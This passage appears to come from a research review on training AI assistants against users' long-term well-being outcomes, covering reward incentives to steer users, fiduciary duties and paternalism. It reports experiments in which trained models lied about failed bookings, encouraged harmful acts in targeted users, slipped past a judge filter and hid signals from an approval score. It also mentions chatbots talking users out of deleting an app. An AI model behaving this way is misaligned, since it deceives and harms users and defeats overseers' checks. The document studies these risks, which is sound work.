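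A platform can use a satisfaction survey to ask a small share of users whether an item was worth their time, then train a model to predict everyone else's answers and add the weighted prediction to its ranking formula. Denton and colleagues note that some platforms have tried to build well-being measures from users' direct feedback, but that optimising for long-term well-being remains unsolved. Like a rating of one reply, a survey about one post doesn't measure how a year of such posts affected the user.

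The best-documented attempt to change the goal began at Facebook in January 2018, when Mosseri (2018), then head of the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would prioritize posts that spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people. The company also had a commercial reason. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports from internal documents that people had been commenting, liking and resharing less during 2017, and that Facebook devised the new measure quickly that December.

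Facebook's aim was closer relationships, and its proxy was a points system called "meaningful social interactions". *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* gives the point values, taken from reporting by the Wall Street Journal. A like was worth one point, a reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment or message 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. These numbers had the same role as λ. Before the multipliers, ten significant comments, even angry ones, earned more points than 250 likes.

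Fortune (2018) reported that users at first spent roughly 5% less time on the site. Facebook accepted this loss of engagement for its new goal, at least for a while, and Mark Zuckerberg defended it as good for the company in the long term.

The side effects came from what the points rewarded. According to Nieman Lab (2021), a 2019 report found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns, and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages. The Wall Street Journal (2021) quoted an internal memo in which Facebook's data scientists wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. The data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the formula weighted heavily. Some European political parties told Facebook they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

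The memos don't show how much of this would have happened anyway, since angry posts also spread under the old formula. We also can't learn much from the episode about training on outcomes that a company has measured, because Facebook's points counted events on its own site. A long quarrel between two old friends could score the same as a long friendly exchange. If Facebook had also asked a random sample of users whether they felt closer to their friends, it could have checked the points against its stated aim.

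### Changing the product instead

A developer could address the problem by changing the product instead of the training. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that this is appealing because a company can change an interface or an instruction faster than a training objective, and can govern it more easily. Some of their proposals work this way. An assistant could watch for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance or growing certainty based on weak evidence. It could then slow down, name the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help. This might be enough for the user who asks about their partner every week, if the assistant remembers earlier chats.

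They nevertheless think product design is not enough. If training still rewards immediate approval, they argue, the model's habits will keep conflicting with the product's rules, and later optimisation may gradually weaken those rules. Kirk and colleagues offer some support, since their simulated users easily persuaded a model to abandon a written instruction.

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, suggests that retraining is not always necessary. They made their neutral chatbot by filtering its replies, without retraining the model, and its users still had slightly higher social satisfaction than users of the sycophantic one. When researchers already know which behaviour does harm, a filter may take less work than a new objective, and it is easier to undo.

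A filter can remove only what its designers thought to look for. Training on outcomes might also correct harmful habits that nobody has identified, such as failing to ask a question the assistant should ask. The clearest demonstration so far that training on outcomes can change what a model learns used simulated shoppers looking for televisions.

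## How rewarding life outcomes can reward steering the user

The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues had product facts as an independent check, but a survey of how someone's life is going has none. The person answering has been talking to the assistant for weeks, and those conversations may have changed both their life and how they judge it. Training that rewards high answers will reward either change if it raises them.

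*Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes that developers turn measurements of users' lives, taken over long periods, into constraints or numerical rewards for training. The main technical objection is that such training can reward any influence on the user's later state, including influence nobody wanted.

### From a reply to a reward

Suppose a developer asks users, 30 days after a conversation, to rate their lives from 0 to 100, and uses the rating as the model's reward. The developer intends the assistant's reply to give the user a more accurate belief, which leads to a better choice, a better life, a higher rating and therefore a higher reward. For the user whose partner is slow to reply, the assistant suggests asking the partner why, the partner explains that work has been overwhelming, and the two agree on a time to talk.

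But the rating also depends on what the user expects, which risks they take and whether they answer at all, and the assistant's reply can affect each of these.

| What the reply changes | Example | Why the average rating rises | Should training reward it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's circumstances | Suggests asking the partner | The relationship improves | Yes |
| The user's expectations | Says most couples barely talk after a few years | The user asks less of the relationship | Only if the old expectation was unreasonable |
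| The user's willingness to make a hard choice | Warns that raising the subject could end things | The user avoids a painful month | Not for that reason |
| Who answers the survey | Treats unhappy users coldly, so they leave | The lowest ratings are missing | No |

Researchers call this an instrumental control incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains it by supposing that an agent could choose how its decision affected one particular thing, separately from everything else. The agent has the incentive if that choice would matter. For a model rewarded on the survey, it would matter for the user's beliefs, expectations, choices and willingness to respond. The model needs no plan or ill will to steer the user, because training reinforces whatever replies tend to precede high ratings.

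Hard choices can score poorly under a 30-day reward. Someone who leaves a dull job to train as a nurse might rate their life at 50 after a month and 75 after two years, when they would have rated it at 60 throughout if they had stayed. At 30 days, staying earns ten points more. A later survey would correct this case, but some choices never raise a person's rating. Someone who spends a year caring for a dying parent may be less happy than they would otherwise have been and still be glad they did it.

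Dropout can raise the score without changing anyone's life. Suppose 50 users rate their lives at 70 and another 50 at 40, for an average of 55. If 25 of the unhappy ones stop answering, the average becomes

(50 × 70 + 25 × 40) / 75 = 60,

though nobody is better off. To earn the same five points by helping, the assistant would have to raise all 50 unhappy users from 40 to 50. On the WHO-5, that would be a clinically meaningful improvement for every one of them.

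Dropout distorts any survey, but training a model on the results tends to make the distortion grow, because replies that drive unhappy users away look better than they are and become more common. A developer can fill in the missing answers, but that creates other incentives. If a missing answer counts as the user's previous rating, the model still scores higher when someone whose life is getting worse stops responding. If it counts as zero, the average in the example drops to 45, and the model can raise its score by pestering people to respond.

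### Which self should judge the result

Preference training normally assumes that people's preferences stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person scores each action with a reward function R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so the same person may later score the same action differently.

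In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates this and scores it at −100. But seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further dose at +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, its total after n steps is

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2),

which is positive from the third step on. The best policy is therefore to convert him.

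Asking Bob afterwards doesn't help, since by then he approves. Carroll and colleagues show that if only his final judgement counts, the system earns more reward by converting him, even when it plans only one step ahead. A later judgement is often better informed, which is why hindsight ratings worked for shoppers. But an assistant that can influence the user's judgement can earn approval by changing what the user approves of.

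Serving the user's earlier self also has problems. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this initial wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him at it even after he finds he dislikes it. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his preferences, an assistant with the same objective would keep him one.

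The numbers alone don't show whether an influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. For instance, Bob's scores could equally describe someone who dreads therapy and later values it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise concludes that once a model allows preferences to change, someone has to decide which changes count as improvements.

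Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that standard.

Surveying users later has mixed effects. Over a longer horizon, training can reinforce forms of influence that take many conversations, and these have more time to raise ratings. Suppose lowering a user's expectations reduces goodwill by 20 points once but adds 5 points to each monthly rating. The total gain exceeds the loss from the fifth month. But a longer horizon also captures delayed harms. Clickbait, for example, raises clicks at first but erodes trust later, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

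### Training on simulated users' approval

Leaving out life outcomes and training only on what happens in the chat, which a developer might consider safer, doesn't remove the incentive to steer the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models.

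Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy-style chats, the model encouraged users who rewarded it for support to take drugs or turn violent. When a booking tool failed, the model told users the booking had succeeded, or asked whether they still wanted to make the trip. When users asked whether to try something harmful, it left out the dangers. It also agreed with extreme political views.

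In the therapy setting, the team made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model still learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change.

Anderson and colleagues want training to put explicit limits on manipulation. Williams and colleagues tested a similar approach, using another language model to filter out training conversations it judged harmful. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder to detect with the judge model. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

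When the team let the trained model reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. So if a model's reasoning cites the user's well-being, that is only weak evidence that the reply serves the user.

These experiments show that training can produce this behaviour under favourable conditions, but they don't measure how common it is in real products. The team designed the settings to reward harm and acknowledges that one of them was unrealistic. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly, but all the models date from 2024.

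The closest real case is the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, for which OpenAI had added a thumbs-up signal, though the harm was less targeted than in the simulations. Later, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied models that compete for audiences, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reported experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. Those experiments separately measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed. A life-outcome survey would miss the tactics because it measures only results.

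In some of these cases, a later survey would reward manipulation less. A user who arrives at the airport without a ticket will discover the chatbot's lie, and someone who took up drugs on a chatbot's advice may well be worse off a month later. Thumbs-up clicks reward both replies before the consequences arrive. Both signals therefore reward steering, but of different kinds, and no experiment has yet compared them on real users.

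### Rewarding some routes and not others

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes rewarding a system only for effects it produces through approved causal paths. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the system's action had not affected the delicate part.

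In the paper's example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Under the path-specific objective, the reward is calculated as if the person were still standing there, so pushing earns nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent does take the short path, so it still responds to events it didn't deliberately cause.

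For an assistant, the delicate part could be the user's expectations. Suppose a user's rating is 50 plus ten times the difference between how good the relationship is and how good they expect it to be, each out of ten. The relationship is a 5 and the user expects a 7, so the rating is 30. These are the results of two possible replies:

| Reply | Relationship | Expectation | Ordinary reward | Reward with expectation held at 7 |
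|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the couple talk | 6 | 7 | 40 | 40 |
| Persuades the user to expect less | 5 | 5 | 50 | 30 |

Ordinary training favours lowering the user's expectations, whereas the path-specific objective favours the talk. The path-specific objective replaces U(a, Z(a)) with U(a, Z(ā)), where a is the reply, ā is a default reply, and Z is the user's expectation after each.

The assistant isn't rewarded for improving someone's expectations either. A user who believed that a good partner answers every message within five minutes might benefit greatly from expecting less. Beliefs are even harder to handle, because both intended and unwanted effects pass through them. If the developer excludes every effect that passes through belief, the assistant gets no reward for telling the user something true and useful. The developer would have to separate accurate beliefs from convenient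 ones, which is the judgement the method was supposed to avoid.

The calculation also requires an estimate of what the user would have expected after a reply they never received. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify these effects over several steps without further assumptions. Removing the incentive to influence users also doesn't remove the influence. In their simulation of a recommender system, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but some drift occurred even when the recommendations were random. An assistant with no incentive to lower expectations could still lower them as a side effect of reassuring the user.

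### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Another remedy is to have a human or AI overseer judge the long-term value of each step, instead of rewarding the step for what actually happens later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose this in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The model receives the immediate reward for each step plus the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The high rating in week seven would therefore not reward a model for spending six weeks lowering a user's expectations, though the overseer's approval of those steps could.

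In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. When trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. When trained with MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but did better on separate tests.

The protection depends on keeping observed outcomes out of the approval score. In another test, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loans. The team had built the data so that knowing the nationality would improve the decisions. The model trained with MONA didn't use nationality. But when the team based the approval score on a frozen model's decisions about the rewritten applications, the trained model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrites.

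A developer who fed the 30-day survey into the approval score would risk bringing back the incentive to steer the user. Farquhar and colleagues make this objection to Liang and colleagues' hindsight ratings. An overseer can still apply written principles drawn from earlier trials.

MONA's main drawback is that the model won't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. If asking an odd question in the second week helps people months later, outcome training might teach the model to ask it, but MONA probably wouldn't. MONA also can't correct sycophancy, since a single flattering reply can win approval without any longer plan. The model can still gain by making the overseer too optimistic about a reply. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) says the central difficulty for content recommendation is building an approval score that reflects real value to the user instead of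 engagement, and assistants face the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when they thought developers could still detect and correct most such behaviour.

### Penalties for changing preferences

A developer can instead penalize the model for changing what users want. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a program on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change its users' preferences. They then rewarded the recommender for choices that users would value under their current preferences, their initial ones, and the ones they would have developed "naturally". Nobody can observe those natural preferences, so the researchers approximated them by simulating users who received random recommendations.

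In simulation, the penalty reduced the engagement score from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. But the value of what users chose, judged by their initial preferences, rose from −0.08 to 6.21. Without the penalty, the recommender had moved users towards content they would initially have considered worthless. Most of the benefit remained when the team trained the recommender on predicted user behaviour, as a company would have to. However, the team deliberately designed the simulation so that manipulating users increased engagement, and real preferences are more complicated than simulated ones.

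For an assistant, the developer could estimate the natural course from comparable users who haven't yet received a new feature. The penalty would still apply to any unusual change, including a user's new interest in learning to program or decision to give up a grudge. It also discourages influence without ruling it out. If a shift in preferences incurs a 5-point penalty but raises later ratings by 8 points, training will still favour it.

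### Keeping the outcome out of training

The simplest protection is to use the survey only as a release test. If a model fails, the developer has to find out why and write a rule or change the training data, because training won't correct harmful habits automatically.

The developer's choice of which version to release still creates some pressure. If one of twenty versions happens to discourage unhappy users from answering, it may get the best average score and be released. This selection is much weaker than training on millions of replies, but it gets stronger as developers test more versions and keep adjusting them to improve the same score.

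If a developer later trains on the survey, as Anderson and colleagues propose, the survey's earlier validation may no longer hold. The developer needs at least one other outcome measure that is never used in training, such as interviews by an outside organisation.

Even an unaffected average can hide harm to a small group, such as the 2% of users targeted in the therapy setting. Evaluators would do better to look separately at users who seem easy to influence and, with consent, read some of their conversations.

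Dropout is easier to detect because it lowers the response rate. In the example with 100 users, the average rose from 55 to 60 while the response rate fell from 100% to 75%, so reporting both figures would give readers a reason to doubt the improvement.

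## Whether an adviser answers for what follows its advice

A developer could leave life outcomes out of the objective, which would avoid the problems of measuring users' lives and of models learning to influence the measurements. Whether that would be acceptable depends on what the developer owes its users. One view is that the developer shares responsibility for effects it could have foreseen and owes users something like the care a doctor owes a patient. A narrower view is that an assistant should do what it is asked and leave the rest to the user.

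### What a developer can foresee

Suppose that reassurance about a slow partner leads one person in a thousand to spend another year in a relationship they later wish they had left. A friend who gives that reassurance once has a 0.1% chance of causing that harm, and few people would blame the friend. A developer whose assistant gives it to ten million people can expect about 10,000 such cases. Although giving any single reply is not a fault, the developer shaped how the assistant tends to reply and could have shaped it differently. The developer can also estimate how many people will be worse off, though not which ones.

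Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the developer is also best placed to notice a change that takes months. A user reading their own chats one exchange at a time can hardly detect it, but the developer can find it in data from many users. Lange concludes that developers have an "obligation to know", so a developer that could detect a pattern of harm and doesn't look is at fault, even if it couldn't have prevented the harm. Without such a duty, a company could escape responsibility by collecting no evidence.

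The law usually requires only reasonable enquiries. If a company says that monitoring would cost too much, Lange wants independent reviewers to examine its cost estimates and publish what they find. Enquiries that are reasonable for a company with a billion users may be too much for a start-up. Lange also concedes that looking for harm gives a company more power over the people it observes.

Foresight alone doesn't establish responsibility. A road map publisher can foresee that some buyers will crash on trips they would not otherwise have taken, but hardly anyone would hold the publisher responsible. The 10,000 cases must also be weighed against all the users the same reassurance spared a pointless argument. And each user decides whether to stay, which reduces the developer's share of the responsibility even if it doesn't remove it. An assistant differs from a map mainly because people rely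 on its judgement about their own case, as they would on a professional's.

### Doctors, lawyers and teachers

Laukkonen and colleagues compare an AI assistant to a physician and a lawyer. A physician's job is to promote health, not only to prevent disease or follow the patient's instructions. Clients go to a lawyer for better knowledge and judgement than their own, but they keep the final choice. Anderson and colleagues add the therapist who doesn't accept every story a client tells and the mentor who doesn't praise every idea.

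People don't judge professionals by results alone, because a patient can die after excellent treatment or recover after negligent treatment. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) makes a similar point about parents, who must act in their child's interest even though few people expect them to be perfect. The comparison with professionals therefore supports a duty to find out how users are doing and to change practices that harm them. It gives much less support to rewarding a model for every extra point of user well-being, which would be closer to paying doctors according to how happy their patients are.

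The comparison also has weaknesses. Doctors have a defined area of responsibility, years of training and their patients' consent, and they are liable for negligence. A dermatologist is not at fault for failing to notice that a patient's marriage is unhappy. A general assistant has no such boundary. It may serve a programmer with a bug or someone grieving, and neither has agreed to have their life assessed. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that teachers and therapists also combine care with authority, and it is unclear how much authority an assistant should have.

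Another difference strengthens the case for a duty. Lange observes that doctors and teachers can't rewrite the terms of the relationship on their own, whereas a developer designs the assistant, sets the terms and can later change both.

One objection is that an assistant is only a tool, and nobody expects loyalty from a hammer. Erickson replies that a hammer doesn't offer guidance on every part of someone's life, and that the duty of loyalty would fall on the company anyway. Erickson bases this duty on the company designing the assistant to seem like an attentive human adviser. It therefore wouldn't cover a terse, impersonal assistant, even though that assistant could give the same bad advice to people who rely on it just as much.

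### Information fiduciaries

A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act in another person's interest. Doctors, lawyers and accountants owe their clients fiduciary duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argues, in work including *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), that online companies such as Facebook and Google should owe their users similar duties. In December 2018, more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill along these lines.

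Haupt's response, *Platforms as Trustees* (2020), quotes Balkin's definition, which covers special duties about information that a business obtains through the relationship. Such duties could stop a company from exploiting what a user has confided about their partner. But reply A, the reassuring one, could harm the user without misusing any information, so a duty would have to be broader to cover an assistant's advice.

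Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that the proposal would work even for personal data. They fear it would make people complacent about the power of large platforms and lead them to give up on stronger regulation too early. In a summary for the LPE Project, they point out that, unlike most doctors and lawyers, the directors of a company like Facebook already owe duties to its shareholders. New duties to users could therefore divide the directors' loyalties.

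*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, a reply on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that this misdescribes corporate law and that fiduciary duties have adapted to other industries, such as asset management. Lange responds by limiting the proposal to assistants that people use over long periods and whose developers have in effect undertaken, through the product's design, to act for the user. He also intends it to supplement regulation and competition policy.

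Narrowing the proposal doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Lange notes that a financial adviser's commission is at least separate from the advice, whereas engagement can be part of what a model's training optimises. In his view, feedback that reflects real benefit creates no conflict, and satisfaction ratings are an imperfect proxy that a competent developer should correct. Retention and revenue do create a conflict, because the company gains from them. If they influence training, the developer must remove the conflict, stop it from affecting decisions or, failing both, give up the activity.

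This conflict can be a breach of duty even if no user is harmed. Lange compares it to that of a trustee who invests a trust's money in a venture she profits from, and who is at fault even if the venture succeeds.

A company could meet this duty of loyalty by no longer training its assistant for engagement, even if it never counted users' well-being. The duty of care would then require it to check for harm. Neither duty obliges it to make users' lives as good as possible. Legal scholars also debate what loyalty means. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) asks whether it should mean doing what people ask or making decisions in their best interests, while *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) understands it as alignment with their assessed best interests.

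### The case for doing what is asked

An assistant usually knows little about the user's life. When a user describes a quarrel with a partner, for example, the assistant hears only one side, while the user knows the partner, the history and what they can tolerate. The user also bears the consequences, which gives them a reason to get the decision right.

There is little evidence that assistants improve users' lives. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, advice on personal problems improved later well-being no more than a chat about hobbies did. A doctor would have little reason to offer a treatment with that record to patients who hadn't asked for it.

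A narrow assistant is also easier to check. A user who asks for a summary can compare it with the original, but can't easily tell whether an assistant left something out because it predicted that they would be happier not knowing. A developer with a mistaken theory of relationships could also build it into advice for millions of people, while a friend with the same theory affects only a few. And users can also get help from friends, doctors and therapists, who can see more of their lives.

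The main difficulty for this view is that a request often doesn't determine the answer. When the user asks whether slow replies mean trouble, reply A and reply B both respond to the question. In preference training, the judges' approval decides between them. An assistant that "only does what it is asked" may therefore be following a standard the user never chose. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly argue that rules that seem neutral contain hidden values. For example, a model may refuse to help build a bomb but agree to help run a factory farm more efficiently.

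A defender of the narrow role can answer that accuracy should decide which reply the assistant gives. The most accurate reply is that nobody can tell from a few slow messages, and that the partner would know. So an honest narrow assistant would probably avoid the worst of reply A without predicting anyone's well-being. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues offers some support for this answer, since their neutral chatbot served users slightly better outside the chat just by avoiding validation.

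Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, defend a position between obedience and optimising outcomes. They think matching a user's preferences is fine for limited tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people can usually say how much quality matters compared with cost. It works less well for an assistant that helps someone for years, because preferences change and some options are hard to compare. They would train such an assistant to meet standards for a good assistant, and society would have to work out those standards. Raters already judge replies by standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness, so the change would be smaller than it sounds.

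In this account, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what the person wants. When the person faces a hard choice, it helps them make an informed decision and doesn't "try to optimize that person's life". But it may put their deeper values before their immediate request, discourage them from acting in anger, and refuse to harm others.

This seems the most defensible version of the narrow role, but it still needs evidence about outcomes. Doctors follow standards of care instead of trying to maximise each patient's happiness, yet they revise those standards when trials show a treatment does harm. A developer that wants to know whether its assistant helps people make informed decisions has to find out what happens after the chat.

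### When the relationship shapes the request

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) raise a further problem for obedience in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. Like Carroll and colleagues, they reject the assumption that a person's preferences stay fixed, and they expect an AI to influence those preferences more in a long relationship. "Socioaffective alignment" means aligning a system with human goals while accounting for how the user and the AI influence each other.

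They are particularly concerned about "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to get short-term rewards, such as longer chats or better ratings, in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. In one of their examples, Replika chatbots tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

If last Sunday's reassurance is partly why the user asks again this Sunday, the assistant has helped create the request it is now fulfilling. This argument is weaker for a single question from a stranger, and it doesn't determine how the assistant should respond. Kirk and colleagues describe dilemmas between present and future interests, between guidance and self-determination, and between AI and human companionship, without claiming to resolve them. They relate these dilemmas to the psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness, which at least suggests what a developer could test,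 such as whether a user gets better at handling an unanswered message.

### Avoiding harm and promoting good

Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, think an aligned assistant must balance the claims of the user, the developer, society and the AI system itself. In their view, an assistant is misaligned if, for example, it serves the developer at the user's expense, or if it gradually weakens the user's skills to nobody's benefit. They say alignment requires avoiding such failures but leave open whether avoiding them is enough. In the chapter on well-being, Tomašev, Ktena and others say assistants should not harm users' well-being but take no position on whether they should aim to raise it above a baseline.

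That combination corresponds to a constraint without a target. Ordinary morality offers some support for it. Most people think it is worse to injure a stranger than to fail to help one, and a landlord must not poison the tenants' water but needn't improve their diet. People also agree more easily on what counts as serious harm than on what counts as a benefit, and a model that has met a minimum standard gains nothing more by influencing how its effects are measured.

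But the moral asymmetry is weaker for someone who has agreed to help. A doctor who merely avoids making patients worse is a poor doctor. Laukkonen and colleagues also doubt that developers can list every harm in advance as systems take on more tasks. They suggest that a positive aim might prevent harms nobody has listed. They base this on an analogy with people, whose psychiatric symptoms can be reduced by work on their strengths, rather than on a result about models.

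Harm isn't always easy to recognise. Anderson and colleagues point to childbirth and hard exercise, which can be painful and still be part of a good life. A rule that a user's mood must not fall below a set level would penalise an assistant that helped someone through a necessary but miserable conversation.

A constraint also needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide whether a reply counts as harmful. Suppose the user rates their life at 6 before a difficult month. At the end of the month, they would rate it at 5 with no assistant, 5.5 with reply A and 6.5 with reply B.

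| Baseline | Reply A compared with it | Verdict on reply A |
|---|---|---|
| The user's earlier rating (6) | −0.5 | Harm |
| No assistant (5) | +0.5 | Benefit |
| The better available reply (6.5) | −1.0 | Harm |

The comparison with no assistant fits the ordinary meaning of harm best, because a user's bad month doesn't by itself count as harm by the assistant. It is also a lenient test, since a flattering assistant can pass if its flattery is better for the user than having no assistant. If the developer always uses the best available reply as the baseline, the floor rises with every improvement and the constraint effectively becomes a target. The asymmetry therefore supports a constraint as the default, but not a particular floor. A developer needs a further reason to justify a higher floor, such as a promise to the user.

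### Coding, relationship advice and companionship

Lange thinks a developer either has fiduciary duties or doesn't, but how demanding those duties are depends on what the product is for, how much users disclose and how long they are meant to keep using it. The duties are therefore more demanding for a companion app than for a productivity tool. He thinks the developer of a general assistant can also have these duties if someone uses it for months, customises it and trusts it with personal information.

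The arguments above suggest different duties for different uses:

| Use | Who can judge the result | What the developer plausibly owes |
|---|---|---|
| Coding request | The user, usually at once | Working code, plus occasional studies of wider effects such as lost skills or contact with colleagues |
| Relationship advice | The user, but only partly and often later | Honesty about what the assistant can't know, and a floor on harm across many users |
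| Companion app | The user for comfort, the developer for slow changes across many users | Regular checks for isolation and dependence, no training on retention, and notice before major changes |

The case for making an outcome a training target is strongest when the product promises that outcome. If a company sells an app as a way to become less lonely, users have asked for that result and can fairly expect the company to pursue it. Training could still reward the wrong way of getting a good score, so the company might do better to use the outcome to choose between versions than to train on it.

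A general assistant can't apply these duties by sorting its users into types, because one person may need all three kinds of help in one evening. Anderson and colleagues describe reported cases in which users mentioned distress or lost sleep and the assistant carried on as an enthusiastic collaborator. They say current systems have few ways to change roles deliberately. A widow who asks for help with a spreadsheet of funeral costs should get the spreadsheet. If she adds that she hasn't slept for a week, a good assistant would respond to that too, and it can do so without scoring how her life goes afterward.

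## Whether optimising for a user's well-being is paternalistic

A widow who asks an assistant for a spreadsheet and mentions that she hasn't slept for a week might say that her sleep is none of the assistant's business. Other users could make the same objection to any assistant trained to improve their lives. They would be accusing its developer of paternalism, which roughly means overriding people's choices for their own good.

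### Dworkin's definition

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin sets out three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002). X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing something if:

1. it interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy,
2. X does it without Y's consent, and
3. X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

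Lying to someone counts as interference even though it involves no force, and so does withholding information they have a right to. Interference can lack consent even if the person never objects, since people can't consent to something they don't know about. Paternalism also requires acting for the person's good, so a company that flatters people to keep them subscribed is not being paternalistic, though it may be behaving worse.

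Dworkin also distinguishes soft from hard paternalism, using an example from the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Someone is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and a bystander who doesn't speak their language can't warn them. A soft paternalist would hold the person back only to find out whether they know about the damage, and would let them cross if they do. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop them even if they know.

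Another distinction is between interfering with people's means and interfering with their ends. Some drivers care more about safety than convenience but still don't wear a seat belt, so a seat belt law helps them get what they want. But a helmet law overrides the ends of a motorcyclist who prefers the wind in their hair to safety.

Suppose a user asks an assistant every week for reassurance about a partner's slow replies. If the user wants the relationship to last and the reassurance is making that less likely, discouraging the habit interferes at most with how the user pursues that goal. If the user understands the risk and still prefers the calm that reassurance brings, discouraging the habit interferes with what the user wants. The assistant might not be able to tell from the transcript which case it is dealing with.

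### Five designs

A developer that cares about users' lives could build this into an assistant in several ways, and Dworkin's conditions apply differently to each.

| Design | Does it interfere? | Without consent? | Only for the user's good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | Only if the user has a claim to the help | Yes | Often not, since refusals also protect other people and the company |
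| Silently redirecting users | Yes | Yes | Yes, if that is the developer's aim |
| Disagreeing openly, with reasons | No, unless it turns into pestering | Usually | Usually |
| Opt-in well-being mode | Sometimes | No, for anything the user understood when choosing it | Yes |
| Floor against serious harm | Depends on how the model stays above it | Usually | Mostly |

It can be hard to tell whether a refusal is paternalistic. Dworkin describes a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to another child to manage. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it is unclear whether the father has interfered with anyone's liberty. Users have no general claim to an assistant's help either, and can usually ask elsewhere. But if a user asks about the risks of a medicine they already take, and the assistant withholds the answer to spare them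 worry, the refusal is much closer to a doctor hiding a diagnosis.

Secretly redirecting users is the clearest case of paternalism. Suppose a developer trains its model, without telling anyone, to give users who worry about their relationships a little less reassurance each week and to bring up their friends more often. Even if all of these users benefited, they could neither accept nor resist the influence because they wouldn't know about it. *Internal and External Paternalism* defends a broader definition of paternalism than Dworkin's, one that covers interfering with a person's decision-making and acting in ways that are merely indifferent to their values. Secret redirection would meet that definition even if users could still ask for anything they liked.

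Under a test Dworkin discusses, an influence limits someone's autonomy if they would reject it on learning about it and it would then stop working. A developer could describe the tendency to a sample of users and ask whether they object. The influence may not need to be secret to work. In a study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, a default option had just as much effect when researchers told people they had chosen it because it usually works.

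Openly disagreeing with someone hardly interferes with their freedom to choose. A warning on a cigarette packet leaves smokers as free as they were before, and reply B, which suggests asking the partner, does the same for the user.

A floor against serious harm limits what the developer may release or reward, so by itself it doesn't restrict users. But a model could stay above the floor by refusing, quietly changing the subject or disagreeing openly, and the developer has to make sure training doesn't favour the first two. A law imposing the floor would interfere with the company. If users had knowingly accepted the risk, Dworkin would call this "impure" paternalism, as with a ban on making cigarettes. He contrasts such bans with laws against air pollution, whose victims haven't accepted the risk. Slow harm that users can't detect is more like pollution, so a floor is easiest to justify for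 that kind of harm.

### The objection from autonomy

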